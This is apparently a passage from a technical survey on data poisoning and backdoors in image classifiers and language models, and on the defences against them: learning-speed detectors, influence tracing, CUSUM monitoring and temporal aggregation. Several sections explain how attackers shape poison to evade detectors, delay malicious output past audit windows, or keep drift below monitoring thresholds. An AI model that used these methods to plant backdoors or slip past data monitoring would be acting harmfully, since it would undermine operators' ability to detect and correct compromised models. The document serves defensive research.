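Some poison is instead learned slowly. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on poisoned text. It learned the real task before the trigger, so training it for fewer epochs, at a lower learning rate or with fewer trainable parameters protected it. In one test, shrinking a bottleneck in the trainable part from 32 dimensions to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) likewise found that the success of its poison rose relatively slowly, and recommended stopping training early.

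The apparent conflict with the CIFAR-10 results may arise because the models differed in what they already knew. The image networks began with random parameters and had to learn what a cat looks like, so the white square was the easiest thing to learn. RoBERTa had already learned a great deal about language, which made judging film reviews easy too. If that explanation is right, how quickly a model learns the poison relative to the clean data depends on how easy the trigger is compared with the task. An exception in the RoBERTa experiments fits this explanation. On news articles, triggers that changed the grammar of whole sentences still worked after shorter training, and Zhu, Qin and colleagues suggest that these triggers altered the articles so much that the model learned them easily.

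An operator would need to know whether a backdoor is learned quickly or slowly, because each remedy fails in the other case. Stopping training early would produce a poorly trained classifier that still contains the fast backdoors, while isolating the samples that the model learns first would miss the slow ones. *CleanCLIP* (2023) found a related problem in models that match images with captions. The model learned poisoned pairs early, but when the researchers flagged the best-matching 10% of pairs at a given epoch, no single epoch worked well in all settings.

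### Natural features that work like backdoors

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, no method can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the correct labels. The classifier tended to label pictures containing a hat as cats. The edited pictures were plausible, and nothing in them marked the hats as an attack.

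An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and antlers can similarly make a CIFAR-10 classifier predict "deer". A model might learn such features early for the same reason it learns a white square early.

Every detector relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Defences that look for unusual clusters in a model's internal values depend on those values separating poisoned samples from clean ones. Others depend on the trigger being small, or on poisoned samples not helping the model with clean ones. Detectors based on learning speed depend on the model learning the trigger faster or more slowly than the natural features.

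Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when k training examples contain that feature, leaving out the example under test. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

This is the gain from adding one more example. To illustrate it, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, so that k varied from model to model.

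Khaddaj and colleagues answer their own objection by arguing that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker trigger. This is convincing for an operator who wants to remove the most effective shortcut, whoever put it there, but less reassuring for one who wants to keep rare but useful data. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves mention a rare breed of dog as a strong feature, because accuracy on that breed rises quickly with each extra picture.

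### Attackers who adjust the learning speed

An adaptive attacker can try to make poisoned samples look ordinary in the training record. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) tested this against a defence that, in its final stage, sorts samples by how much their loss falls. The attacker trained a clean model, then shaped the trigger so that poisoned samples had small gradients on that model and clean samples had large ones. The backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time with it. According to the paper, the attack probably failed because the trigger was fitted to the attacker's model and did not carry over to the defender's.

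*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) considers an attacker who deliberately slows the learning of poisoned samples. Its defence adds a branch that should absorb whatever the model learns fastest, so samples learned slowly might end up in the main branch. The attack planted a backdoor with a success rate of 99.99%, so a backdoor can be learned slowly and still be strong, contrary to what the early results on CIFAR-10 suggested.

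In both tests the attacker had to finish the poison before training began and could not watch the defender's model. The attacker in Pang and colleagues' work recalculates the poison at every step, and so could use the real model to adjust each sample's loss. Nobody seems to have tried this against a detector based on learning speed.

### Fine-tuned language and multimodal models

Fine-tuning a large model often takes only a few epochs, so each sample's learning curve has only two or three points. Much of the newer work looks for other signals. *GradSentry* (2026) needs no learning curve because it filters the data before fine-tuning starts. It computes each sample's gradient at the model's output layer and measures how widely that gradient spreads over different directions. Clean samples mostly reinforce what the model has already learned, so their gradients concentrate in a few directions,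 while those of backdoor samples spread more widely.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses the sequence of changes between checkpoints to evaluate a fine-tuning run as a whole, so it can't identify individual samples. Its backdoored models gave toxic answers to at least 99.7% of prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without, so ordinary testing would probably have missed them. The method's original reference patterns didn't cover backdoors, so the researchers had to build a new one from 24 reference runs for each base model. An operator could do this only for known kinds of attack. The size of the updates alone was a much weaker signal.

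*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes EVO-Detect, a detector for models that take both images and text. It also uses trajectories, but these run over the first five tokens of the model's answer, not over training steps or layers. The auditor feeds each sample back to a model already fine-tuned on the suspect data. At each of the five tokens, EVO-Detect records how the last layer divides its attention between image and text, and how much the prediction changes when the auditor removes either one. It then compares these curves with those of 64 clean samples and sets its threshold using harmless but unusual samples.

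Detection required several tokens. The F1 score, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was 19–25% with one token and 83–97% with five. Over four datasets and two models, filtering and retraining cut the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 3.3% and barely changed performance on clean data. Among the earlier detectors compared that also examine attention, the best left the attack success rate at 44.4%.

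An attacker who knows the length of the window can start the malicious output after it. With a combined image-and-text trigger and a seven-token delay, the attack succeeded 43.3% of the time after filtering with the five-token window and 3.3% of the time with a twelve-token window. Huang and colleagues suggest longer or sliding windows for high-risk audits. An audit takes about four seconds per sample, or more than four days for 100,000 samples processed one at a time. The detector also became considerably less reliable when 10% of the supposedly clean reference samples were poisoned.

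### The same poison in different company

All these detectors score each sample, but a sample's effect can depend on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the new copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

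Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task with the name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves only the name. A simple regression gives the share of the trait that the trigger brings out as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If we set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, L for 5,000 poisoned examples is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

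This complicates the earlier finding that clean text on the same subject limits the effect of poison. In the experiments on well-known facts, the clean statements directly contradicted the false ones. But the clean lists here never mention Michael, so they teach the model when not to answer in German without contradicting the backdoor.

An operator who tests a suspicious subset by training a model on it alone could therefore conclude that it is harmless. Methods that concentrate poison to strengthen the backdoor could fail for the same reason, because they remove the clean examples that provide the contrast, but Clarke and colleagues did not test such methods. The effect also disappeared for some amounts of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect and 500 were enough. A different model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, needed no clean data once it had about 50,000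 poisoned lists.

### Documents that a model sees only once

A language model usually trains on most of its pre-training text only once. The training program therefore records one loss per document, measured before the model has learned anything from it, which leaves no loss curve to examine. Poison can still work after a single pass. In one test by Clarke and colleagues, a model trained once on each of 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists answered Michael in German 84% of the time. Ten passes over a tenth of the data gave 72% and 77% in two sets of runs.

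A trainer who saves checkpoints can reconstruct an old document's loss curve by computing its loss at each checkpoint. *Rho-1* (2024) measured the loss on individual tokens after every billion tokens of training and sorted these tokens into four groups by whether their loss fell, rose, stayed high or stayed low. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) followed a million tokens and found that the loss on each tends to drop within a limited stretch of training, and that the timing varies widely between tokens. The smooth curve that operators usually watch averages over these drops.

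Such curves are hard to interpret because clean text varies so much. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) recorded curves for a million tokens that the models had not trained on. The loss on individual tokens often rose and fell suddenly, and the models learned frequent tokens earlier and forgot them less. An early drop in loss may therefore only mean that a word is common. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues might not produce a drop at all, since random text stays hard to predict even after a model has learned when to write it.

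A comparison model helps show how much a model learned from a document and how much it learned elsewhere. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tracked the loss on three batches during pre-training, both for the main model and for one that never saw those batches. If both models improve equally on a batch, the improvement came from other text. But few operators can afford to pre-train a second large model for comparison.

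Computation is an obstacle even without a second model. Measuring the loss on a document takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring the whole dataset at ten checkpoints would take more than three times as much as training. Scoring a random 1% would be feasible, but would include only two or three of 250 poisoned documents.

Checking whole training steps takes less computation, since an auditor can pick steps at random. *PoTS* could detect poisoning in most of the language models it studied once 10% of the samples in a step were poisoned. However, Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents at random, so few of their largest model's training steps would have contained more than one.

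## Tracing a behaviour back to the updates that caused it

Once a poisoned model has produced a bad output, the operator can use that output to search for the training samples that caused it. The gradient of the loss on the output gives a direction in parameter space, and some of the training samples pushed the model along it. *Poison Forensics* (2021) calls the search for those samples the poison traceback problem. Its tool starts from a misclassified input and groups the training samples by their effect on the parameters. It then uses a fast unlearning method to discard groups that didn't contribute to the error, until only the responsible samples remain. If the operator recorded where each sample came from, the trace can lead to the source.

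### A sum over checkpoints

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the loss on one test sample z′ through training. Each time the model trains on a sample z, the loss on z′ changes, and TracIn credits that change to z. If every update uses a single sample, the credits add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on z′. This ideal version only works if the operator chooses z′ before training starts. The practical version uses saved checkpoints:

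influence(z, z′) = Σ η_i ∇L(z; θ_i) · ∇L(z′; θ_i), summed over the checkpoints i

A positive score means training on z lowers the loss on z′. To trace a bad output, the operator labels z′ with the model's wrong answer, so that high scores mark the samples that pushed the model towards the mistake.

These invented gradients compare one poisoned sample with one mislabelled sample at three checkpoints:

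| Checkpoint | η | Bad output | Poisoned sample | Mislabelled sample | Poison's contribution | Mislabelled sample's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (4, 1) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The mislabelled sample scores 1.01 and the poisoned one only 0.102. But 100 such poisoned samples would have a total influence of 10.2, about ten times the mislabelled sample's. Someone who checked only the highest-ranked samples would find the mislabelled one and might miss the poison.

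Garima and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 after giving 10% of the training images wrong labels. They ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss, and the top fifth contained over 80% of the wrong labels. Two older methods found fewer than half in their top fifth. One of these, influence functions, estimates the effect of removing a single sample and retraining. It is poorly suited to poison that works by repetition, because removing one of many near-copies changes almost nothing.

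The formula's approximations were fairly accurate on a small handwritten-digit model, where predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. The choice of checkpoints matters more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are tiny once the loss has levelled off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists using selected checkpoints as a possible source of error. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the ideal version unrealistically assumes one-sample batches and no momentum.

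### Why poison can score low

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, tested TracIn and competing methods on a case that should have been easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an aeroplane, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet no method consistently ranked these zeros among the five most influential training samples.

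The networks had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. A low loss usually means a small gradient, and therefore a small TracIn score. Loss-based detectors can find some backdoor samples because networks learn them quickly, but this also makes TracIn likely to miss them.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its own length before taking the inner product:

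GAS(z, z′) = Σ η_i cos(angle between ∇L(z; θ_i) and ∇L(z′; θ_i))

GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. In the table's example, the poisoned sample now scores 0.21 and the mislabelled one 0.15, so their order reverses. In the test with the zeros, this kind of renormalisation improved ranking quality up to 25-fold. However, the scores no longer add up to the change in loss. They show which samples moved the model in the right direction, but not by how much.

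### Finding the attacker's target

An operator may suspect poisoning without having seen a bad output. Hammoudeh and Lowd noticed that an attacked input has an unusual number of highly influential training samples, compared with the few strong influences among many weak ones on an ordinary input. Their procedure, FIT, computes the influence of every training sample on each input being examined. It scores each influence by its distance from the median, divided by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. It then ranks the inputs by, for example, their tenth-largest score, so that one stray sample can't make an input look like a target.

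After picking a likely target, the operator removes the most influential samples, retrains, and repeats until the model's answer changes. The table shows what this process removed in four attacks when the operator started from a real target.

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in images | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned film-review sentences | 99.6% | 0.02% |
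| Poisoned images, one target | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure continues until the attack fails on the starting input, so its effect on other inputs is better evidence that it works. After the researchers traced one target, the success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor.

The film-review result also compares well with those of detectors that have no target. The procedure removed nearly all of the 50 sentences the attacker had planted among about 67,000, along with only about 13 clean ones.

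Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried an adaptive attacker who shaped poisoned images to keep their GAS scores low. The target's average rank slipped only from 1.16 to 1.28. They expect detection to fail when there are fewer poisoned samples than the rank FIT examines, when poison makes up about 10% of the data and no longer stands out, or when each poisoned sample is no more influential than a clean one. A patient attacker who can supply thousands of weak samples would aim for the last of these.

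### Dropping samples whose gradients stand apart

Influence can also guide a defence during training, before anyone has seen a bad output. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, examined attacks that alter 500 CIFAR-10 images to make a network misclassify one chosen photograph. When the network trained from scratch, the attack succeeded with only a subset of about 8% of those images and failed without that subset. As training went on, the gradients of the images in the subset moved away from those of their own class and from one another.

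The defence, EPIC, looks for this isolation. After a warm-up period, it repeatedly picks 10–30% of the images in each class as representatives and assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops any representative with no other images assigned to it. The comparison needs only the gradients at the network's last layer, so the method adds little time. In tests on 100 poisoned datasets, EPIC cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, while ordinary accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%.

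Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, retested EPIC against the same type of attack and got less favourable results on which images it removes. EPIC discarded 39–40% of CIFAR-10 but caught fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned images. Discarding the same number of images at random would have caught nearly 200. The attack's success rate still fell from 75–100% to 5–10%.

Dilution can't explain that, since the poisoned share of the remaining data rose from 1% to about 1.4%. The result fits the claim that a few dozen images cause most of the damage. But only about 0.3% of the discarded images were poisoned, so EPIC's list would be useless for finding out who supplied the poison.

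SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, starts from evidence that a successful trace might provide. It compares every other image with 20 that an expert has verified as clean and two confirmed as poisoned. In the same tests, it found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and removed less than 2% of the data. It was weaker against four backdoor attacks, which still succeeded 13–46% of the time.

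Looking for isolated gradients may also fail to catch an accumulative attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade EPIC by making poisoned samples whose gradients cluster together. An attacker who fills whole batches with images that push the model in a coordinated direction might produce such clusters without intending to evade EPIC.

### Provenance tracking and filters before training

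*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) records how individual samples affect parameter updates throughout training. The idea comes from taint tracking, a security technique that follows untrusted data through a running program. PoisonSpot scores each sample from its recorded effects and rejects those with high scores.

*Checkerboard* (2026), which proposes an attack with correctly labelled images, independently tested PoisonSpot by planting 20 such images in CIFAR-10. PoisonSpot caught one and wrongly flagged 74% of the clean samples, whose gradients varied so much that the poison did not stand out. It also needed over 100 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers could not run it on a larger image collection. Attack designers choose attacks that evade existing defences, so PoisonSpot may do much better against others.

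*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by using no gradients from the model under attack. It uses a first-order influence analysis only to work out what poison in a collection of captioned images should look like. A small set of poisoned samples has to push the model in the same direction many times, so the samples probably share something, such as a phrase or an odd pairing of image and text. The filter uses ready-made image and text encoders to compute six features, including how often a caption's phrases recur in the collection and whether the caption resembles those of similar images. It flags samples that rank near the top on several combinations of features, and determines how many to remove.

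Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 of them, the attack's success rate after filtering was at most 1%. In one attack, though, the filter removed 91% of the poison and the success rate stayed at about 94%.

TraceGuard also needs a fairly high poison rate to work. When Li, Xiao and colleagues varied the share of poisoned samples in one attack, the filter missed the poison at every rate they tried below 5%. On collections with no poison, it still removed 5–10% of the data, or 20% when the collection mixed several sources. Some attackers who knew how it worked also got past it. One used two alternative phrases, which cut the share of poison caught to 13%. TraceGuard is useful when an operator can accept losing clean data, but it can't explain a particular output after training.

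### Attribution for language models

TracIn needs the gradient of every training sample at every checkpoint used. For a language model that makes one pass over its pre-training data, computing these gradients at a single checkpoint takes about as much work as pre-training itself. Storing them in full is infeasible because each is as large as the model. Garima and colleagues compressed the gradients of their largest image classifier to 1,472 numbers per sample. After saving the compressed gradients, the operator can investigate each new bad output by quickly searching them for similar gradients.

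Compression has made these methods feasible on large models. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, runs several of them on models with 110 billion parameters using four Nvidia H200 GPUs. Its throughput is on average 3.2 times that of the fastest competing library.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the finished model towards the suspicious output and, separately, away from it, then measure how the loss on each training document changes. This requires no old checkpoints or per-document gradients. But the operator has to measure the losses again for every output investigated, and the result doesn't show when in training the influence occurred. The researchers still call attribution for language models a fundamental open problem.

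Thinly spread influence is harder to deal with than the amount of computation required. If the clean documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set were about as long as the 250 poisoned ones, the set would contain roughly 150 million documents. A method that wrongly flagged only one in a million would still flag about 150 clean documents.

Adding up scores by website or supplier could help, because many small contributions from one source would then show up as a single large one. *GRASP* (2026) already works with groups of documents, but it does so to predict which subsets of pre-training data will be most useful. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that people should judge attribution by whether it improves pre-training decisions. An investigator's equivalent test is to remove the top-ranked documents, retrain and see whether the bad behaviour disappears.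 Hammoudeh and Lowd could do that with small models, but few operators could afford to retrain a large one.

### Quiet updates that receive no blame

Nobody seems to have tried these methods on an accumulative phase followed by a trigger batch, so what follows is inferred from their formulas. TracIn attributes to each update the change in loss that occurred during it. The accumulative updates leave the validation loss almost unchanged, so TracIn should attribute almost none of the damage to them. In Pang and colleagues' main experiment, dividing up the lost accuracy in the same way would attribute about 98% of it to the trigger batch, which contained only clean images.

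Computing TracIn more exactly would not help, because even its ideal version attributes each change in loss to the step at which it occurred. The checkpoint version ignores the order of the training data, even though sensitisation depends on that order. Garima and colleagues consider ignoring it an advantage because the order differs from run to run.

TracIn can miss updates that do harm only by changing the effect of a later update. Consider a model with two parameters, x and y, that both start at 0, and a validation loss of 5 + x(y − 1). Each of 100 quiet updates raises y by 0.1, and the loss stays at 5 because x is still 0. The trigger batch then raises x by 0.1. Since y is now 10, the loss rises by 0.9, whereas without the quiet updates it would have fallen by 0.1. TracIn gives every quiet update a score of zero and attributes the whole rise to the trigger batch.

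The missing quantity is the amount by which a quiet update on batch A increased the harm later done by trigger batch B. To second order it is

η² ∇L(A) · [H(V)∇L(B) + H(B)∇L(V)]

where H(V) and H(B) are the second-derivative matrices for the validation set and the trigger batch. In the example this comes to 0.01 for each quiet update and 1.0 for all 100, which is exactly the difference between a rise of 0.9 and a fall of 0.1.

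ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so each of these matrices has about 120 trillion entries. The formula uses only the product of each matrix with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. If the model had barely changed during the quiet updates, the operator could compute the bracket once and take its inner product with each update's gradient.

Over 1,000 updates, however, later training alters the effect of earlier steps, so the operator would have to carry the bracket backwards through the run, multiplying it by I − ηH(S_k) at each step k. Here I is the identity matrix and S_k is the batch at step k. Garima and colleagues mention an earlier method that similarly uses second derivatives to follow a sample's influence through batches that don't contain it.

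This calculation requires every batch in its original order and the parameters at every step. Storing the parameters for 1,000 steps would take about 44 gigabytes for ResNet-18 at four bytes per parameter, and 14 terabytes for a language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. An operator with fewer checkpoints could replay the training between them if the program reproduces each step exactly. Momentum would add terms to the calculation. Like the attacker's expansion, the scores would be better for ranking the quiet updates than for measuring their shares of a 54-point collapse.

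Another check takes less compute because it needs no second derivatives. The operator restores older checkpoints, trains a copy of each on the trigger batch and measures the damage. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the damage grew with the number of quiet updates, so the replays should show roughly when the preparation began. If the growth is steady, the operator can search 1,000 checkpoints with about ten replays by repeatedly halving the interval. The operator could then compute second-order scores only for the updates in that stretch of training.

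## Tests and guarantees for poison spread over time

Tracing starts only after a model has misbehaved. To notice slow poison earlier, an operator can monitor the data as it arrives. Even without knowing who sent the data, they can add up small departures from normal across the whole stream, much as SafeguardSGD adds up each worker's gradients.

### The CUSUM test

The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM:

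S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the latest measurement, m is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero, and the operator raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Because of the allowance, S tends to fall when measurements are normal. The maximum keeps S from going below zero, so a long normal period can't offset a later rise.

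Suppose users of a spam filter normally mark 10% of loan adverts as "not spam", with a day-to-day standard deviation of one percentage point. The operator investigates any day when the rate exceeds 13%, and also runs CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. An attacker's accounts start voting on day 3.

| Day | Marked "not spam" | Change in sum | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.6% | −0.9 | 0 |
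| 3 | 11.3% | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 10.9% | +0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 11.6% | +1.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 11.1% | +0.6 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 11.8% | +1.3 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 10.7% | +0.2 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 11.5% | +1.0 | 5.4 |

No single day comes close to 13%, but the sum passes 5 on the seventh day of the attack.

### Delay and false alarms

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the real alarm. For independent measurements that follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives the average times to an alarm below, in days. The allowance is again 0.5, and the shifts are in standard deviations.

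| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay for a shift of 1 | Delay for a shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 8 | 77 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 | 142 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 16 | 738 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 makes false alarms 57 times rarer. It only doubles the delay for the larger shift but increases it almost tenfold for the smaller one. The smaller shift is less than the allowance, so the sum tends to fall even during the attack and reaches the threshold only by chance. A smaller allowance would help, but the operator would then need a higher threshold to avoid extra false alarms. With a threshold of h = 5, an operator who monitors 1,000 separate measurements should expect about one false alarm a day across all of them.

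If the defender knows exactly how the measurements will change, no other test has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same rate of false alarms. In the classical theory, this delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, point out that this assumes a change of fixed size. An attacker who knows γ can choose a smaller change when γ is larger. The delay can then grow in proportion to γ, so detecting the attack may take about as long as waiting for a false alarm.

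An attacker who shifts the mean of a normal distribution has to shrink the shift in proportion to 1/√γ. This follows the square-root rule for drift, because after γ steps a shift of that size adds up to about one standard deviation of the accumulated noise. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) measures the attacker's damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the average detection delay. The next table applies this measure to a continuous-time test that averages one false alarm every 10,000 steps. It assumes the defender knows the exact shift in advance, which favors the defender.

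| Shift per step | Average delay in steps | Total push before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 2,560 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |

The best slow attack achieves about five times the total push of the fast one. Its total grows with √γ, so making false alarms four times rarer lets the attacker push twice as far. These totals overstate the damage when clean data pulls the model back during the attack.

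### When the data changes by itself

A CUSUM alarm shows that the measurements have changed but not why. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measured how much unpoisoned data can change, using 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published between 2012 and 2017. Most of the site's 41 categories appeared in only some of the months. A classifier trained on the latest month alone labelled 59.0% of the "World News" headlines correctly, while one trained on the latest twelve months labelled 25.6% correctly. For travel headlines, the extra data raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.3%. A monitor that still used last year's average as its normal level could easily have raised an alarm about world news without any attack.

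Recalculating m from recent data avoids many such alarms but, like any rolling baseline, is vulnerable to the boiling frog attack. If m is the average of the last 30 days and the share of adverts marked "not spam" rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, each day's value stays about 0.16 points above m, well within the allowance. With a fixed m, the gap would reach 3.65 points after a year.

After an alarm, the operator could run the same test on votes from long-standing customers, a more trusted sample, and investigate only if the two sums diverge. This works as long as the attacker doesn't control many old accounts and the two groups' votes normally change together.

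### A CUSUM test on poisoned robot data

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested CUSUM against an attacker who tries to make poison look normal. A simulated robot planned its movements with a world model pretrained on a million clean transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. The model then trained on 5,000 new transitions, and the attacker could falsify the next state in up to 10% of them.

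The attacker first searches for a world model that would make the robot plan badly. It then chooses false states that minimise

(1 − α)(1 − cosine of the angle between the gradients) + α × (sum of squared size differences)

One gradient comes from the poisoned data, and the other would move the model towards the harmful version. Each size difference compares an alteration with the clean model's ordinary prediction error, so a weight α near 1 favours alterations about as large as that error.

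The detector's x(t) was the distance between the recorded next state and the clean model's prediction. The researchers set m to the median distance in clean data and scored each trajectory, a recorded sequence of movements, by its highest value of S. They chose a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean trajectories. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

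| Task | Weight α | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing an object | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Pushing an object | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.5 | 0.530 | 10% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

In the pushing task, with α at 0.5 or 0.9, the test flagged four of 50 poisoned trajectories and three of 50 clean ones. The walking task had only ten trajectories of each kind, so its percentages are very rough. Still, detection got worse in both tasks as the poison became more like clean data.

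A sum can build up only if poisoned measurements are higher than clean ones on average, and the attacker's penalty removes most of that difference. Adding up more of the same measurements would therefore help only a little. The defender would do better to measure something the poison needs, such as a consistent gradient direction, if it could work out which direction to look for. The detector also scored each trajectory of 100 or 500 steps separately, so the experiment didn't test a sum carried across the whole stream. Hu and colleagues say their results don't rule out stronger detectors.

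How much power the attacker gave up for stealth depended on the task. With a weight of α = 0.9, the poison lowered the robot's average reward for pushing by only 8%, while random alterations lowered it by 17%. In the walking task, poison with the same weight lowered the average reward from 866 to 521, though results varied widely between episodes. A defence that discards the transitions with the largest errors lowered the reward further, to 183. The researchers suspect that the defence was removing clean transitions.

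### Earliness and duration

An operator who can't find the poison may still be able to limit what it does. Most guarantees of this kind assume a maximum number of poisoned samples, which is hard to justify when anyone can post more text or open more accounts. Wang and Feizi instead limit the time that the attacker has. They define two quantities from the dates of the samples that an attacker adds or removes:

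earliness = end of data collection − date of first poisoned sample + 1

duration = date of last poisoned sample − date of first poisoned sample + 1

If collection ends in December and an attacker poisons the data from March to May, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three. The attacker may add or remove any number of samples within those three months.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new classifier in every period on the data from the last n periods. The latest k classifiers then vote on each input. Suppose each period is a month, n = 1 and k = 7, so each of the seven classifiers has seen one month of data. The fourth classifier labels a headline "politics", and the other six label it "travel".

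If an attack started no more than two months ago, it can have affected only the two newest classifiers. The other five cast four votes for "travel" and one for "politics". Even if the attacker controls both new votes, "politics" gets at most three, so the answer cannot change. A three-month attack could affect three classifiers. The remaining four split three to one for "travel", so the attacker could win by four to three. The certified earliness for this headline is therefore two months.

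The certified duration is also two months, because no two neighbouring classifiers could change the result, whenever the attack happened. If each classifier had trained on three months of data, a single month of poison would have reached three of them, and the same votes would give no guarantee for duration. Training each classifier on more months of data doesn't affect the earliness calculation, because poison that started two months ago still can't reach a classifier trained before then.

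Wang and Feizi tested the defence on the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months, updating it monthly. When 24 classifiers voted, each trained on one month of data, a sizeable share of the correct predictions were provably safe from attacks that started up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months. They call the loss of clean accuracy minimal, but the baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, was right only 54.1% of the time, and a headline that the vote gets wrong can't count as protected.

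The guarantee can't extend much further, because an attacker who reaches more than half of the 24 classifiers can control the vote. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 12 months. Temporal aggregation therefore protects well against a short, intense attack but doesn't protect against someone who marks a few adverts every night for two years.

It should also interrupt sensitisation, although Wang and Feizi didn't test this. Each classifier trains separately, so quiet updates in March can't prepare the April classifier for a trigger batch. This benefit disappears if the operator starts each month's classifier from the previous one to save time.

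The method assumes that attackers can't backdate their samples. They may delay a sample, or have someone else's removed and repost it later, but no poisoned sample may carry a date from before the attack. A company that scrapes the web can meet this condition by recording when it first saw each page, without knowing who wrote it. The training procedure must also produce the same classifier every time it runs on the same data.

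In the main test, each classifier trained only a final layer on features from the same pretrained RoBERTa model, so voting added little computation. But sharing this model also means the guarantee doesn't cover poison in RoBERTa's training data, which could affect all 24 votes at once.

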